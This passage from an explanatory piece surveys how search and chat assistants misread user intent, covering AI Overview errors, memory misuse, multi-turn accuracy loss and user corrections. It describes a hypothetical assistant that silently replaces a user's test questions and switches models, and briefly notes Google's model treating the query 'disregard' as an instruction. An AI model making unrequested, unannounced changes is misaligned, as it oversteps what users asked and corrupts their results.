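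Weller and colleagues reproduce a more dangerous example. When someone asked what to do after a seizure, Google showed a list from the University of Utah's health service that included holding the person down and putting something in their mouth, both of which the university had listed as things not to do.

Google says it uses this format when its systems determine that the format will help people find what they want, both in the extract and by opening the page. That is a reasonable aim, especially for people who search by voice because their hands are busy, but they are also the people least able to open the page and check the extract.

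### Tasks that need several searches

The delivery car example comes from an experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). The researchers noticed in search engine records that people often looked up one car and one measurement at a time. Long queries tended to give poor results, so people split each decision into several short queries, and the search engine had difficulty carrying their goal over from one to the next.

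In the final version of their study, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose between two cars, five times in a row. The right choice was the car with more cargo space relative to its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, which could answer the whole question at once. For the last pair, the researchers included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong because it gave the figure with the back seats up.

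| | Ordinary search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per decision | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choice, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The small difference on the first four pairs could easily be chance. The large difference on the last pair arose because people accepted the model's wrong answers. Of the 30 who asked it a single question about that pair, 23 received a wrong answer, and all 23 made the wrong choice. Nobody who received a wrong measurement asked for it again, even though the figure made a large car seem to have very little room. Afterwards, people rated the language model as reliable as the search engine.

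The 11 people who asked the model four or more questions about the last pair received only correct answers. They may have asked for one measurement at a time, as people do with ordinary search. That would have taken longer but made the model less likely to mix up the measurements.

In a second experiment, with 120 people, the tool highlighted a number in red as a warning when the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult pair, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting and 53% with red highlighting. Adding green for the more probable numbers gave 58%, which isn't clearly better. People who saw red highlighting were much more likely to ask again.

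These experiments used models from 2023, and the researchers deliberately included a question the model got wrong. The results show how people respond to a wrong answer but don't measure how often today's search tools give one.

### When Google adds an answer of its own

Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 (Toniolo, 2026, *Affidarsi ai risultati dell'IA per le ricerche su Google*). These are summaries that a language model writes from several web pages, and Google places them above the links. Within days, people were sharing overviews that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating a small rock every day. The first came from a joke on Reddit and the second from a satirical article. As with Scocca's onions, the words were on the page, but neither author had meant them as advice.

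An AI Overview is unrequested help, since a person who types a query may not want a summary, so Google has to decide when to show one. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found overviews for 13.7% of 55,393 queries in March and April 2026, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Phrasing is sensible evidence for that decision, because someone who asks a question usually wants an answer.

In December 2025, McIntosh's *Bicameral Google is unpleasant* described a search involving the comic strip *Tom the Dancing Bug*. Google's AI overview treated the search as a question about a 12-year-old of that name, stated that no such child existed and suggested other 12-year-olds. McIntosh wondered whether Google now expected everyone to type full sentences.

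In May 2026, a few days after Google announced a redesigned search box, people who searched for "disregard" got the reply "Understood. Message disregarded," according to MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026). They probably wanted the definition, which was still on the page but much further down. Word matching had found the right page, but the language model had apparently treated the query as an instruction. Slashdot's *Google's AI-Powered Search Results Glitched on the Word 'Disregard'* reports that a later search instead produced a list of news stories about the mistake, which also didn't help anyone who wanted the definition.

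Overviews seem to change what people do next. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found, in browsing records from March 2025, that people clicked on a result on 8% of pages with an overview and 15% of pages without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after a page with an overview. Some had presumably found their answer, while others may have given up or believed something false, and the records don't show which. The queries that produce overviews also differ from those that don't, so the overviews may not have caused the whole difference.

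### How accurate the overviews are now

The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews for the New York Times on 4,326 factual questions. *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, in The Decoder, reports that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. But in February, readers could not verify 56% of the correct answers from the linked pages, up from 37%.

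A Google spokesperson, quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), said the study had "serious holes". The spokesperson objected that the questions came from an old benchmark that contains errors, that one AI had graded another, and that people don't search Google for such things. The last objection is strong. OpenAI compiled the benchmark from questions that its own models often got wrong, so everyday searches may well be easier. The objection to AI grading is weaker, because Oumi checked by hand how often its graders were right and accounted for this in its estimates.

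*Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports a more favourable figure, with the linked pages failing to support 11% of individual claims. This may be compatible with Oumi's result, because an overview usually makes several claims. If an overview made seven, each with an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, the chance of at least one unsupported claim would be 1 − 0.89⁷, or 56%. An unsupported claim can still be true, but the reader can't confirm it by following the links.

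Neither study shows that people would have been better off without these overviews. The Decoder points out that Oumi didn't compare the overviews with ordinary results, which can also be wrong. Google has updated its models since February, so the error rate may have fallen further.

### What a wrong answer costs

A useless link in a list of search results wastes little time. Skipping nine of them at two seconds each takes 18 seconds, and the person still controls the search. The links don't interrupt other work, as an unwanted offer of help can. A wrong answer at the top of the page also takes only seconds to read, but the person may act on it without looking further.

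In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, using the language model saved 1.8 minutes per decision, but a wrong answer from it lowered the share of right choices by 46 percentage points. If 9% of answers are wrong, as in Oumi's February test, 100 decisions would take three hours less and include about four more mistakes, or one for every 43 minutes saved. At October's error rate of 15%, there would be one for every 26 minutes saved. These figures combine different systems and tasks, so they are only illustrative. Most people would accept the extra mistakes to save time when looking up a film's running time, but not when buying a car.

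Wrong answers to medical questions can do serious harm. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) submitted 3,611 medical questions to Google and received overviews for 3,481, or 96%. Good medical answers are also especially valuable, so this rate isn't necessarily too high, but it leaves few cases in which Google could have held back because the model was uncertain.

The red highlighting suggests that showing uncertainty would help. But Common Sense, which tests products for children's safety, found in July 2026 that Google's AI answers expressed similar confidence whether they were right or wrong, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). It also found that parents and schools couldn't turn the answers off. By contrast, Lumière's users could set how readily it offered help.

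Google's other remedy is AI Mode, a version of Search that lets people ask follow-up questions. Stuff reports that Google moved it to the centre of Search in May 2026. AI Mode can handle tasks that once took several searches. The programmer Simon Willison typed a statement about Anthropic cutting up books to train its AI, with "bought" misspelled as "but", and asked whether other laboratories did the same. AI Mode drew on 11 sites and answered in a single reply.

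If an answer looks wrong, the user can ask AI Mode to check it. In an essay linked by Willison (2025), Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to evaluate online sources, asks whether such an answer is really wrong or the user has "just failed to iterate it". Asking for a check is good advice for someone who already doubts the answer, but the people in the car experiment who received a wrong measurement either had no doubts or didn't act on them.

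So far, these mistakes have mostly harmed users rather than Google. That may be changing in Germany, where a court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, according to *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026). If false overviews cost Google money, it has more reason to show only the links when its model is likely to be wrong.

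## Chat assistants that lose or overstep the active topic

Google's AI Mode can take follow-up questions because its language model receives the earlier exchange along with each new message. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work the same way. They handle Ana's "What about tomorrow?" easily, but they can still misjudge the active topic.

### The whole conversation as input

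Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, write out what such a model receives. If u stands for a user's message and a for an assistant's reply, the conversation that the model reads before its third reply is

(u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃).

The third reply then joins the list, the user adds u₄, and the model reads the whole list again. This basic design has no slot for "forecast" or "Porto" and no separate record of what the user is trying to do, so the model has to infer these from the text each time.

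Developers don't have to decide in advance which details to carry over, but a transcript doesn't mark which tasks are finished, which remarks were asides or which details the assistant guessed. Ana's question about tomorrow is still ambiguous if she has just set a reminder to buy an umbrella. The assistant's own replies are part of the input too, so a wrong guess can influence the next reply. Some assistants also write plans for themselves, but *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these plans become part of the context too.

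The company running the assistant can add material as well, either to the text the model reads or to the screen the user sees.

### Peloton in a conversation about Elon Musk

On 1 December 2025 Yuchen Jin, co-founder of an AI startup, complained that ChatGPT had shown him the suggestion "Find a fitness class, Connect Peloton" while he was discussing Elon Musk's appearance on a podcast. Jin took it for an advertisement and wrote, "At least match the ad to the topic next time!" His post drew more than 480,000 views, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Doesn't Have Ads*. Other users complained too, especially those paying $200 a month for the Pro plan.

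The suggestion was for one of the apps OpenAI had introduced inside ChatGPT in October. TechSpot quoted Daniel McAuley of OpenAI, who replied that there was "no financial component" but that the lack of relevance made it a bad and confusing experience. On 5 December Mark Chen, the chief research officer, admitted that OpenAI "fell short". TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* reports that the company turned off such suggestions while it worked on "the model's precision", and was considering controls that would let people reduce or stop them.

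A day later Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, wrote that any screenshots people had seen were "either not real or not ads". Startup Daily's *Now you're hallucinating* quotes both this and Chen's apology. The two statements are compatible if Peloton paid nothing, but users can't see whether it paid, and a fitness class has little to do with Musk in either case.

If a suggestion counts as right when the user wants it, precision is the share of suggestions shown that users want. The values in the first section imply that precision must exceed 30% for suggestions to do more good than harm overall. OpenAI could raise precision by showing fewer suggestions, but it would then leave out more of the ones users want. Matching suggestions to the topic would also help, though a relevant suggestion can still be unnecessary. For example, someone planning a workout who already uses Peloton's app wouldn't need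 a suggestion to use it.

OpenAI later began testing real ads. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that they are shown to American users of the free and cheapest plans, and describes a sponsored grocery ad at the bottom of the screen. An ad there is easier to ignore than one in the middle of an answer, but OpenAI also plans to test more conversational ads.

### Memories that turn up in the wrong place

Many assistants now remember facts about a user from one conversation to the next. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), software usually extracts statements such as "the user is vegetarian" from past chats and adds them as text to the instructions for each new conversation. The model therefore receives these statements whatever the new question is about.

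In May 2025 Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume. ChatGPT used his chat history and added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay" in the background, which he hadn't asked for. When he told it to "ditch the sign", ChatGPT removed it.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has complained that a single question from two months ago can keep coming up as "some kind of a deep interest of mine". The blogger mdcramer, who quotes him and has worked on personalized search, argues that most evidence of what a user wants should lose weight quickly. Lumière's designers built this kind of decay into their Excel prototype in the 1990s. A plain list of facts doesn't decay this way unless someone adds dates and the model uses them.

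A stored fact about a user can be true and still not belong in an answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) applies Grice's maxims and sorts memories by how likely the user would be to think of them at that moment. A user who likes Sichuan food would almost never think of that when checking the weather, but might when ordering dinner. A vegetarian would always take their diet into account when ordering dinner.

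Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 questions, each accompanied by memories from an unrelated part of the user's life. The memories distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 failed least often, while Claude Opus 4.5 did best on a separate set of questions that did require memories, which suggests that avoiding irrelevant memories and using relevant ones are different skills.

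*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which memories the model sees. In the table, a higher score in the middle column means fewer unnecessary personal references in answers to unrelated questions. The last column shows how well the same systems answered questions about past conversations. All figures are for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Questions about the past |
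|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.9 | – |
| Plain search for similar text | 77.6 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 6.1 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 56.8 |

Plain search caused the least trouble on unrelated questions. MEMOS and MemU, which organize memories more elaborately, were better at recalling the past but brought it up more often when it wasn't needed. This resembles the trade-off between misses and false alarms, but not a strict one, because MEMOS did better than MemU on both and Mem0 did badly on both.

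Part of the cause was that the memory systems rarely returned nothing. Even when a question had no connection to the user's past, they passed on many memories, most only weakly similar to the question. After adjusting for length, Hu and colleagues found that the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question. Attention is the weight the network gives each piece of text when it produces the next word. The high weights are consistent with the scores, but they don't prove that the memories caused the bad answers.

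Requiring memories to match the question more closely wouldn't remove all the irrelevant ones. Hu and colleagues also wrote questions that resembled something in the user's profile but weren't about the user, and the memories retrieved for these were often very similar to the question. Suppose Ana's assistant knows about her half-marathon, and she asks how long a marathon is because her daughter needs the answer for homework. That memory closely matches the question, but a remark about Ana's training wouldn't help with the homework.

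Memories used where they don't belong can affect an assistant's actions as well as its answers. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that they change the details an assistant fills in when it operates other software. A wrong setting in a command may be harder to notice than a stray sign in a picture.

### One request over several messages

An assistant can also lose the topic without any outside material. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete requests into small pieces. In one example, a school arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies one detail per message.

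A language model played the user and chose which detail to reveal next. The assistant could reply in any form, and the researchers' software scored every attempt at a full answer. The scoring was generous because a conversation counted as a success as soon as one attempt was correct. The experiment covered 15 models and 600 requests for code, database queries, commands to other software, arithmetic, table captions, and summaries. Each model tried each request ten times.

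Scores fell by an average of 39% when models received a request in parts rather than all at once. For GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, the arithmetic score fell from 92 to 71 and the database score from 93 to 46. The models tested, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

Any information lost by splitting and rewording the requests explains only a small part of the drop in scores. When Laban and Hayashi put all the pieces of a request into one message as a list, scores stayed at 95% of the original level.

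The models could still do the tasks. Their best attempts at a given request got only moderately worse, with the 90th-percentile score falling 16%. But the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points, so the same model could succeed in one conversation and fail in another that contained the same details.

Laban and Hayashi identify four causes. The models attempted full answers too early, guessing at missing details. They then relied too much on those attempts, even the wrong ones. They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. They also wrote long replies, which tended to contain more assumptions.

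The snowball problem shows how an early answer can cause a later mistake. Suppose the assistant knows that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but not that any melt, so it answers three hours. When it learns that 8 melt every hour, it could start again, find that Jay gains only 12 an hour, and answer five hours. If it patches its first answer instead, it may calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. That is wrong because more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

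This is an invented mistake, but another of Laban and Hayashi's tests suggests that earlier replies really do get in the way. They gave GPT-4o the same details in five ways:

| How GPT-4o received the details | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 93.0 |
| List of details in one message | 90.9 |
| One detail per message | 59.1 |
| One detail per message, each repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 |
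| One detail per message, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

In the second and last rows, the model answers just after reading every detail in a single message. The main difference is that in the last row an earlier conversation comes before that message, and the score is 14 points lower. If a chat has gone wrong, a user may therefore get better results by copying the requirements into a new chat than by repeating them in the old one.

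The experiment was probably harder than real conversations in some ways and easier in others. Few people reveal their requirements one by one, although GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became unreliable when the researchers split requests into just two messages. A real user might also notice a bad guess and object to it. On the other hand, the simulated user never changed their mind or forgot to mention something.

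### Whether newer models still lose track

Laban's team repeated the test in February 2026 with models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Models improved most on Python programming, where some lost only 10% to 20%.

Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test on five models and published the results in September 2026. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.19 for the older GPT-4o, 0.16 for Grok 4.5 and 0.14 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. That is a modest improvement for two years of development.

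Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss came from the assistant's own words. They replayed 2,973 conversations with the user's messages unchanged but every assistant reply before the last replaced by "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 0.55 to 0.58, because the change helped some conversations and harmed others. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, it fixed 303 of 595 failures but caused 195 of 1,329 successes to fail. All five models did better at issuing commands to other software, but four did worse at writing code, perhaps because the earlier drafts that were removed contained useful work.

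Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model can give a different answer when it tries again. But in a smaller test with one model, replacing the replies worked much better than rerunning the last step with the conversation intact. Deleting everything the assistant said is still too crude a remedy, even though part of it is often harmful. Recent replies were no more likely to matter than old ones, so a reply's position couldn't be used to decide whether to remove it.

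Letting the assistant look things up reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. Handa and Azad gave ten models questions that required several facts, one clue at a time. The drop was 17% without a search system, 16% with one that received only the latest message, and 12% with one that used all of the user's messages. A message such as "it's the one that person directed" is a poor search query without the messages before it.

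Two other studies used different designs, so their figures aren't directly comparable. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used patients' real questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the next, though the follow-ups may have been harder. *UserSWE* (2026) tested programming agents with simulated users over several turns. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in the first turn, but GPT-6-Astra had overtaken it by the eighth. When the simulated user's behaviour varied instead of always being clear and correct, GPT-6-Astra's score fell from 0.66 to 0.58, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. Some current models evidently cope well with users who are sometimes unclear or wrong, at least in programming.

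Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) argue in *Found in Conversation* that the remaining problem is behaviour, since a model that succeeds when it gets all the details in one message must have the necessary ability. They trained five small models to wait or ask for missing details instead of guessing. After this first stage, the models tended to hold back even when they had enough information to answer. A second stage used each model's own performance on the complete list of details as the standard for its final answer in a conversation. On arithmetic, the full training closed 75% to 100% of the gap.

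The overcautious models avoided one error by making the other. Many everyday requests, unlike school problems, have no definite point at which all the details are in. Someone who asks for a birthday toast may prefer a quick draft to five questions about the guest of honour, and can mention the missing details after reading it. Chen and colleagues suggest that common training methods encourage early answers by rewarding the immediate reply rather than the outcome of the conversation.

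### Work nobody asked for

An assistant that fills gaps with guesses can do more harm when it carries out work as well as answering questions. Unannounced changes are especially damaging in an experiment. Suppose someone is comparing two sets of instructions for a model and remarks that the test questions look easy. The assistant replaces the questions and also switches to a newer model. If the score then falls from 80% to 70%, nobody can tell whether the instructions, the questions or the model caused the drop. Someone who doesn't know about the switch will probably blame the instructions.

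The remark about easy questions was relevant to the experiment, and the user might well have wanted harder ones later, but the assistant mistook an observation for an instruction. The user could have answered "Shall I replace them?" in a few seconds, but an unnoticed change can invalidate a day's results. By Horvitz's rule, the assistant should be nearly certain that the user wants a change before making it without asking. Users can in effect raise that threshold by giving the assistant rules against unrequested changes. These rules are usually added to the model's input as more text, so they may make such changes less likely without ruling them out.

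Developers also publish general rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. OpenAI's counterpart, the *Model Spec* (2025), describes the aim as models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers.

In a March 2026 explanation of the document, OpenAI says it covers incomplete instructions. When the model works as an agent, OpenAI expects it to fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The model may therefore guess some of what the user wants, but it has to consider the consequences of a guess. The user probably doesn't want to discuss the name of a results file, and can easily change it later. Replacing the test questions matters more because it alters what the experiment measures.

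OpenAI also says it intends to optimize the model's responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. A grocery ad at the bottom of the screen isn't part of the model's response, so this commitment doesn't determine when OpenAI should show one.

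## How users correct an assistant during a conversation

When Willison told ChatGPT to "ditch the sign" in the picture of his dog, ChatGPT removed it. But the correction didn't necessarily stop ChatGPT from using his chat history for the next picture.

A user may correct an assistant to stop an offer, redirect an answer or change what the assistant does in future. If Ana's assistant suggests a wine while she is making gravy, she might say "not now" to stop the offer, or "never suggest wine" to prevent similar offers. If she asks how much lamb to buy, she might add "for eight people, not six" to redirect the answer.

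A plain "no" could have any of these purposes. If the assistant interprets it too narrowly, Ana has to say it again tomorrow, and if too broadly, she misses suggestions she might have liked on another evening.

### Where a correction takes effect

With a chat assistant, a correction can end up in three places:

| Place | Whose conversations it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the conversation | this one only | until the conversation ends |
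| Stored memory | this person's later ones | until someone deletes or changes it |
| Retrained model | everybody's | until a later version replaces it |

Nearly every correction starts in the text of the conversation, which the model processes before each reply. Talking to a model doesn't change its network. When Ana opens a new conversation, a correction that worked in the previous one has no effect unless other software has saved it.

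A correction can also lose influence within a single conversation. As a chat gets longer, an early correction ends up among the middle messages, and Laban and Hayashi found that models neglect those. The answer that Ana corrected also stays in the chat.

Stored memory preserves a correction only if the software recognizes the remark as worth saving, records it accurately and supplies it at the right time. If Ana says "Never suggest wine", the software could record "Ana doesn't drink wine", and the assistant might then leave the wine out of a sauce.

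Retraining has the widest effect. A company collects feedback from many people, adjusts the network and releases a new version, so Ana's remark would hardly affect it. This is good, because other people may want wine suggestions.

A switch in the settings can be more dependable than any of these, because ordinary program code can check it before every offer. But Ana has to find the switch, and it has to cover the kind of offer that bothers her.

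### What a refusal should change

Suppose the assistant estimates a 30% chance that Ana wants help with the gravy, which is just enough to justify asking in the earlier example. People who want help refuse it 10% of the time, perhaps because their hands are full, and people who don't want it refuse 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such offers, 300 go to people who want help, and 30 of them refuse. The other 700 go to people who don't want it, and 630 of them refuse. The probability that someone who has refused wants help is therefore

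30 / (30 + 630) = 0.045,

or about 5%. At that probability, the assistant should stay silent. To get back to 30%, it would need new evidence that is nine times as likely to appear when people want help as when they don't. If she searched for how to rescue burnt gravy, that might be enough.

Acceptance is also strong evidence, but not proof, because some people accept help they don't want. Participants in the Lumière study, for example, tried out features that bad advice had suggested. With the same figures, a "yes" raises the probability to 79%.

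The assistant learns much less from silence, because Ana may not have heard the offer. If 40% of people who want help ignore an offer, and 60% of those who don't want help also ignore it, silence lowers the probability that she wants help only from 30% to 22%.

The assistant also has to decide how far a refusal applies. "Not now" means that the offer isn't relevant to what Ana is doing, so the assistant can make it again later. "I don't care about wine" is about interest and should rule out other wine suggestions too. "I know how to make gravy" means that she doesn't need the help, and the assistant should record this in its user model as a lasting skill. The assistant can't tell from a plain "no" which of these she means, and asking would interrupt her again. Even a clear "never" may be too broad, because people sometimes wrongly predict which help they will like.

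### Repairing a request that failed

Researchers who study conversation use "repair" to mean what speakers do to fix a misunderstanding, such as rephrasing, correcting the other person or saying no. In 2019 Erin Beneteau and colleagues at the University of Washington reported how ten families with children did this with an Echo Dot, a small Alexa speaker. None had owned such a device before, and all had misunderstandings with it during the four-week study.

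Beneteau, a speech-language pathologist, describes an example in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let’s Work on Your Communication Skills*. A mother suggested that her child find out whether Alexa spoke Spanish, and the child told it to count in Spanish. Alexa replied with "contar", the Spanish verb for "count". The family could tell from this wrong answer that Alexa had recognized the words but taken the request for a translation question, so they could try "count to ten in Spanish" instead.

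Alexa often said something like "I'm not sure", which didn't tell the family whether it had misheard a word, misunderstood the request or couldn't carry it out. *Alexa, You're Really Stupid* (Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cho and Rader found a similar problem with Google Home in 2020. Google Home's most common reply after a failure was that it couldn't help yet, which was accurate but gave people less information than an unrelated answer did.

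It is risky for users to discover a misunderstanding only after the assistant has acted on it, especially if it can buy things or send messages. Beneteau suggests that when Alexa is less than 60% certain of a request, it should repeat what it understood and ask whether that is right. The user can then catch a misunderstanding before there is anything to undo.

Mavrina and colleagues followed nine families as they used an Echo Dot for five weeks. Adults who had abandoned more failed requests were less satisfied, but the number of requests they had repaired made no detectable difference. People may expect their requests to work in the end, so a repair prevents disappointment but doesn't make them more satisfied. With only nine families, though, the study could easily have missed a small effect. The families repeated themselves less as the weeks went by. People were also more likely to rephrase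 a request if they didn't think the misunderstanding was their fault.

Correcting an assistant can be tiring even when it works. *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven pairs of older adults who used a Google Home system to manage their medication. The system recorded 844 interactions over 20 weeks. When it misunderstood them, the participants had to use their routines and things around them at home to work out what had gone wrong. They also expected the system to remember more than it did. If an assistant doesn't remember a change to someone's medication schedule, they may have to explain it again every day.

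### Who does the repairing in chats

Chat assistants accept corrections in ordinary language, so a user can write "I meant JavaScript, not Python" and get a new program. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) measured how often users have to make such corrections. Grounding is how people in a conversation establish that they understand each other.

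They used a language model to label messages from two collections of chats with OpenAI's models. For comparison, they labelled conversations in which a person played the assistant:

| Share of messages | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User corrects the assistant | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases a request | 5% | 4% |
| User asks for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
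| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The figure of 18% is uncertain. Shaikh and colleagues also found that in 10.7% of sessions, people gave up on a chat and started again with the same request within 30 minutes. They describe this as higher than the rate of repair, which is inconsistent with a repair rate of 18%.

They conclude that language models ask for clarification too rarely. But the people who played the assistant asked no more often than the models did, and their users seldom had to correct them. The two groups of users also had different tasks, so the conversations with human assistants may have contained fewer ambiguous requests. The important measure is whether an assistant asks when a request is unclear, which an overall rate doesn't show.

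Corrections tend to come in runs. In one of the chat collections, users had a 12% chance of correcting or rephrasing at the first opportunity, but a 30% chance of doing it again right after they had done it once. In the other, the chance rose from 8% to 32%. This could happen because the first correction failed, or because the model's earlier wrong answers influenced its later ones. But difficult tasks and demanding users would produce the same pattern, even if each correction worked as well as it could.

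To find out whether models ask questions at the right time, Shaikh and colleagues assembled 1,740 real opening requests. They had trained a small model to predict, from the opening request alone, whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something, or would ask a follow-up question. They used its most confident predictions to decide when an assistant should ask first. Models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the right choice for about a quarter of the requests, whereas random choices would have been right for a third. These models answered directly in 96% of the cases that called for a direct answer, but asked a suitable question in only 2% of the others.

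Some of the other requests in the collection may not need clarification. One is "What causes tailbone pain?" Many people would rather see a list of common causes than answer questions first, and they can add details after reading it. The case for asking is much stronger for "I need to remove a heart", which could come from a surgeon, a cook or someone editing a picture.

When Shaikh and colleagues told a small Llama model to ask a question whenever their predictor expected trouble, its score rose to 54%. This method had an advantage because a similar predictor had chosen the right answers for the test. The researchers didn't test whether users liked the extra questions.

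### Undoing a guess

An assistant that doesn't ask has to guess, and the harm from a wrong guess depends on what the assistant does with it. *Interpretive Proactivity* (Wang and Kuang, 2026) distinguishes programs that offer something new, such as a suggested reply, from programs that decide what the user's own input means. Autocorrect is the second kind. It picks a word and inserts it without waiting for approval.

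A person can ignore a wrong suggestion, but to fix a wrong autocorrection they have to notice it, move the cursor back, delete the word and retype it, and sometimes the program makes the same change again. The work grows with the amount of text affected. A bilingual writer whose keyboard switches to the wrong language may have to change the language back and retype a whole sentence.

The action threshold rises accordingly. In an invented example, a correct guess saves the writer two seconds in each case:

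| Guess | Cost if wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested word above the keyboard | 0.5 seconds | 20% |
| Word that autocorrect has already changed | 6 seconds | 75% |
| Language switch across a whole sentence | 38 seconds | 95% |

A mistake the writer doesn't notice can do much more damage than one they have to correct, for example if a wrong word goes out in an e-mail to a customer. A program can mark uncertain guesses, but the overall benefit could be close to zero. Wang and Kuang point to earlier research in which people caught more of the marked mistakes but fewer of the unmarked ones.

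They propose a control for reinterpreting a piece of text, for instance by switching a sentence to the other language in one step instead of deleting and retyping it. Their paper is an argument about design and doesn't measure how much time this would save.

Chat assistants make the same kind of guess when they treat a remark as an instruction, as with the comment about easy test questions in the earlier example. The user could have ignored a suggestion to replace the questions, but after an unannounced change they have to restore the old ones and repeat any tests run in the meantime. Some chat programs let people edit an earlier message and continue from there, which is close to the control Wang and Kuang want. Editing the message removes the misunderstanding from the conversation, but it doesn't necessarily restore files or recall messages the assistant has already sent.

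### How Alexa learned from rephrased requests

A correction that disappears from one person's conversation can still help others if the company records it. Such feedback is explicit when the user states a judgement, with a rating or a phrase such as "not that", and implicit when the company infers one from behaviour, such as rephrasing a request or closing a window.

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Amazon used both kinds to improve Alexa. Speech recognition might turn a request for the band Imagine Dragons into "play maj and dragons", which Alexa couldn't find. Some customers gave up or asked for something else, but others repeated the band's name more clearly and got their music. Amazon could use these second attempts to correct the same error for everybody.

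The system grouped requests into a session if no more than 45 seconds passed between one and the next. A session ended in failure if the customer interrupted Alexa, for example by saying "stop", or left after Alexa had been unable to do something. Every other ending counted as a success. From three months of anonymized sessions, the system calculated how often people moved from each request to another and how often each request succeeded. In simplified form, it replaced one request with another if

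p(people go on to the new request) × p(the new request succeeds) > p(the original request succeeds).

Suppose "play maj and dragons" never succeeds. If 40% of people go on to say "play imagine dragons", which succeeds 90% of the time, that request scores 0.36 (0.4 × 0.9). If 20% ask for pop music instead, which succeeds 95% of the time, that request scores 0.19 (0.2 × 0.95). The system therefore chooses Imagine Dragons, even though requests for pop music succeed slightly more often.

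Alexa made these replacements without asking, because Amazon thought a confirmation question would itself be a nuisance. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 5,679 replacements accurate, which would be barely high enough to justify acting without asking under the values in the first section. In a live comparison of over two weeks, the system reduced failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after the launch, about 12 replacements clearly improved results for every one that made them worse.

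Implicit feedback sometimes led the system to make bad replacements. For example, it changed a request for Lil Wayne's album "Carter Five" into one for "Carter Four". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that Alexa may have been unable to play the newer album for part of the period, so people settled for a similar one and the system treated their second choice as a correction. Amazon removed replacements that failed more often than the original requests.

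Counting silence as success also means the system can't distinguish a satisfied user from one who gets the wrong song and lets it play because it isn't worth correcting. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, a 2022 paper on a later version of the system, still models every session as ending in either success or failure.

Alexa's system updated its replacements every day but used the same ones for every customer. Alexa could therefore repeat a mistake the day after you corrected it, unless enough other people had made the same correction.

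### Corrections in chat logs

People correct chat assistants in more varied ways. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in 223 English conversations with language models and found it in 77 of them. These contained 101 cases:

| What the user did | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
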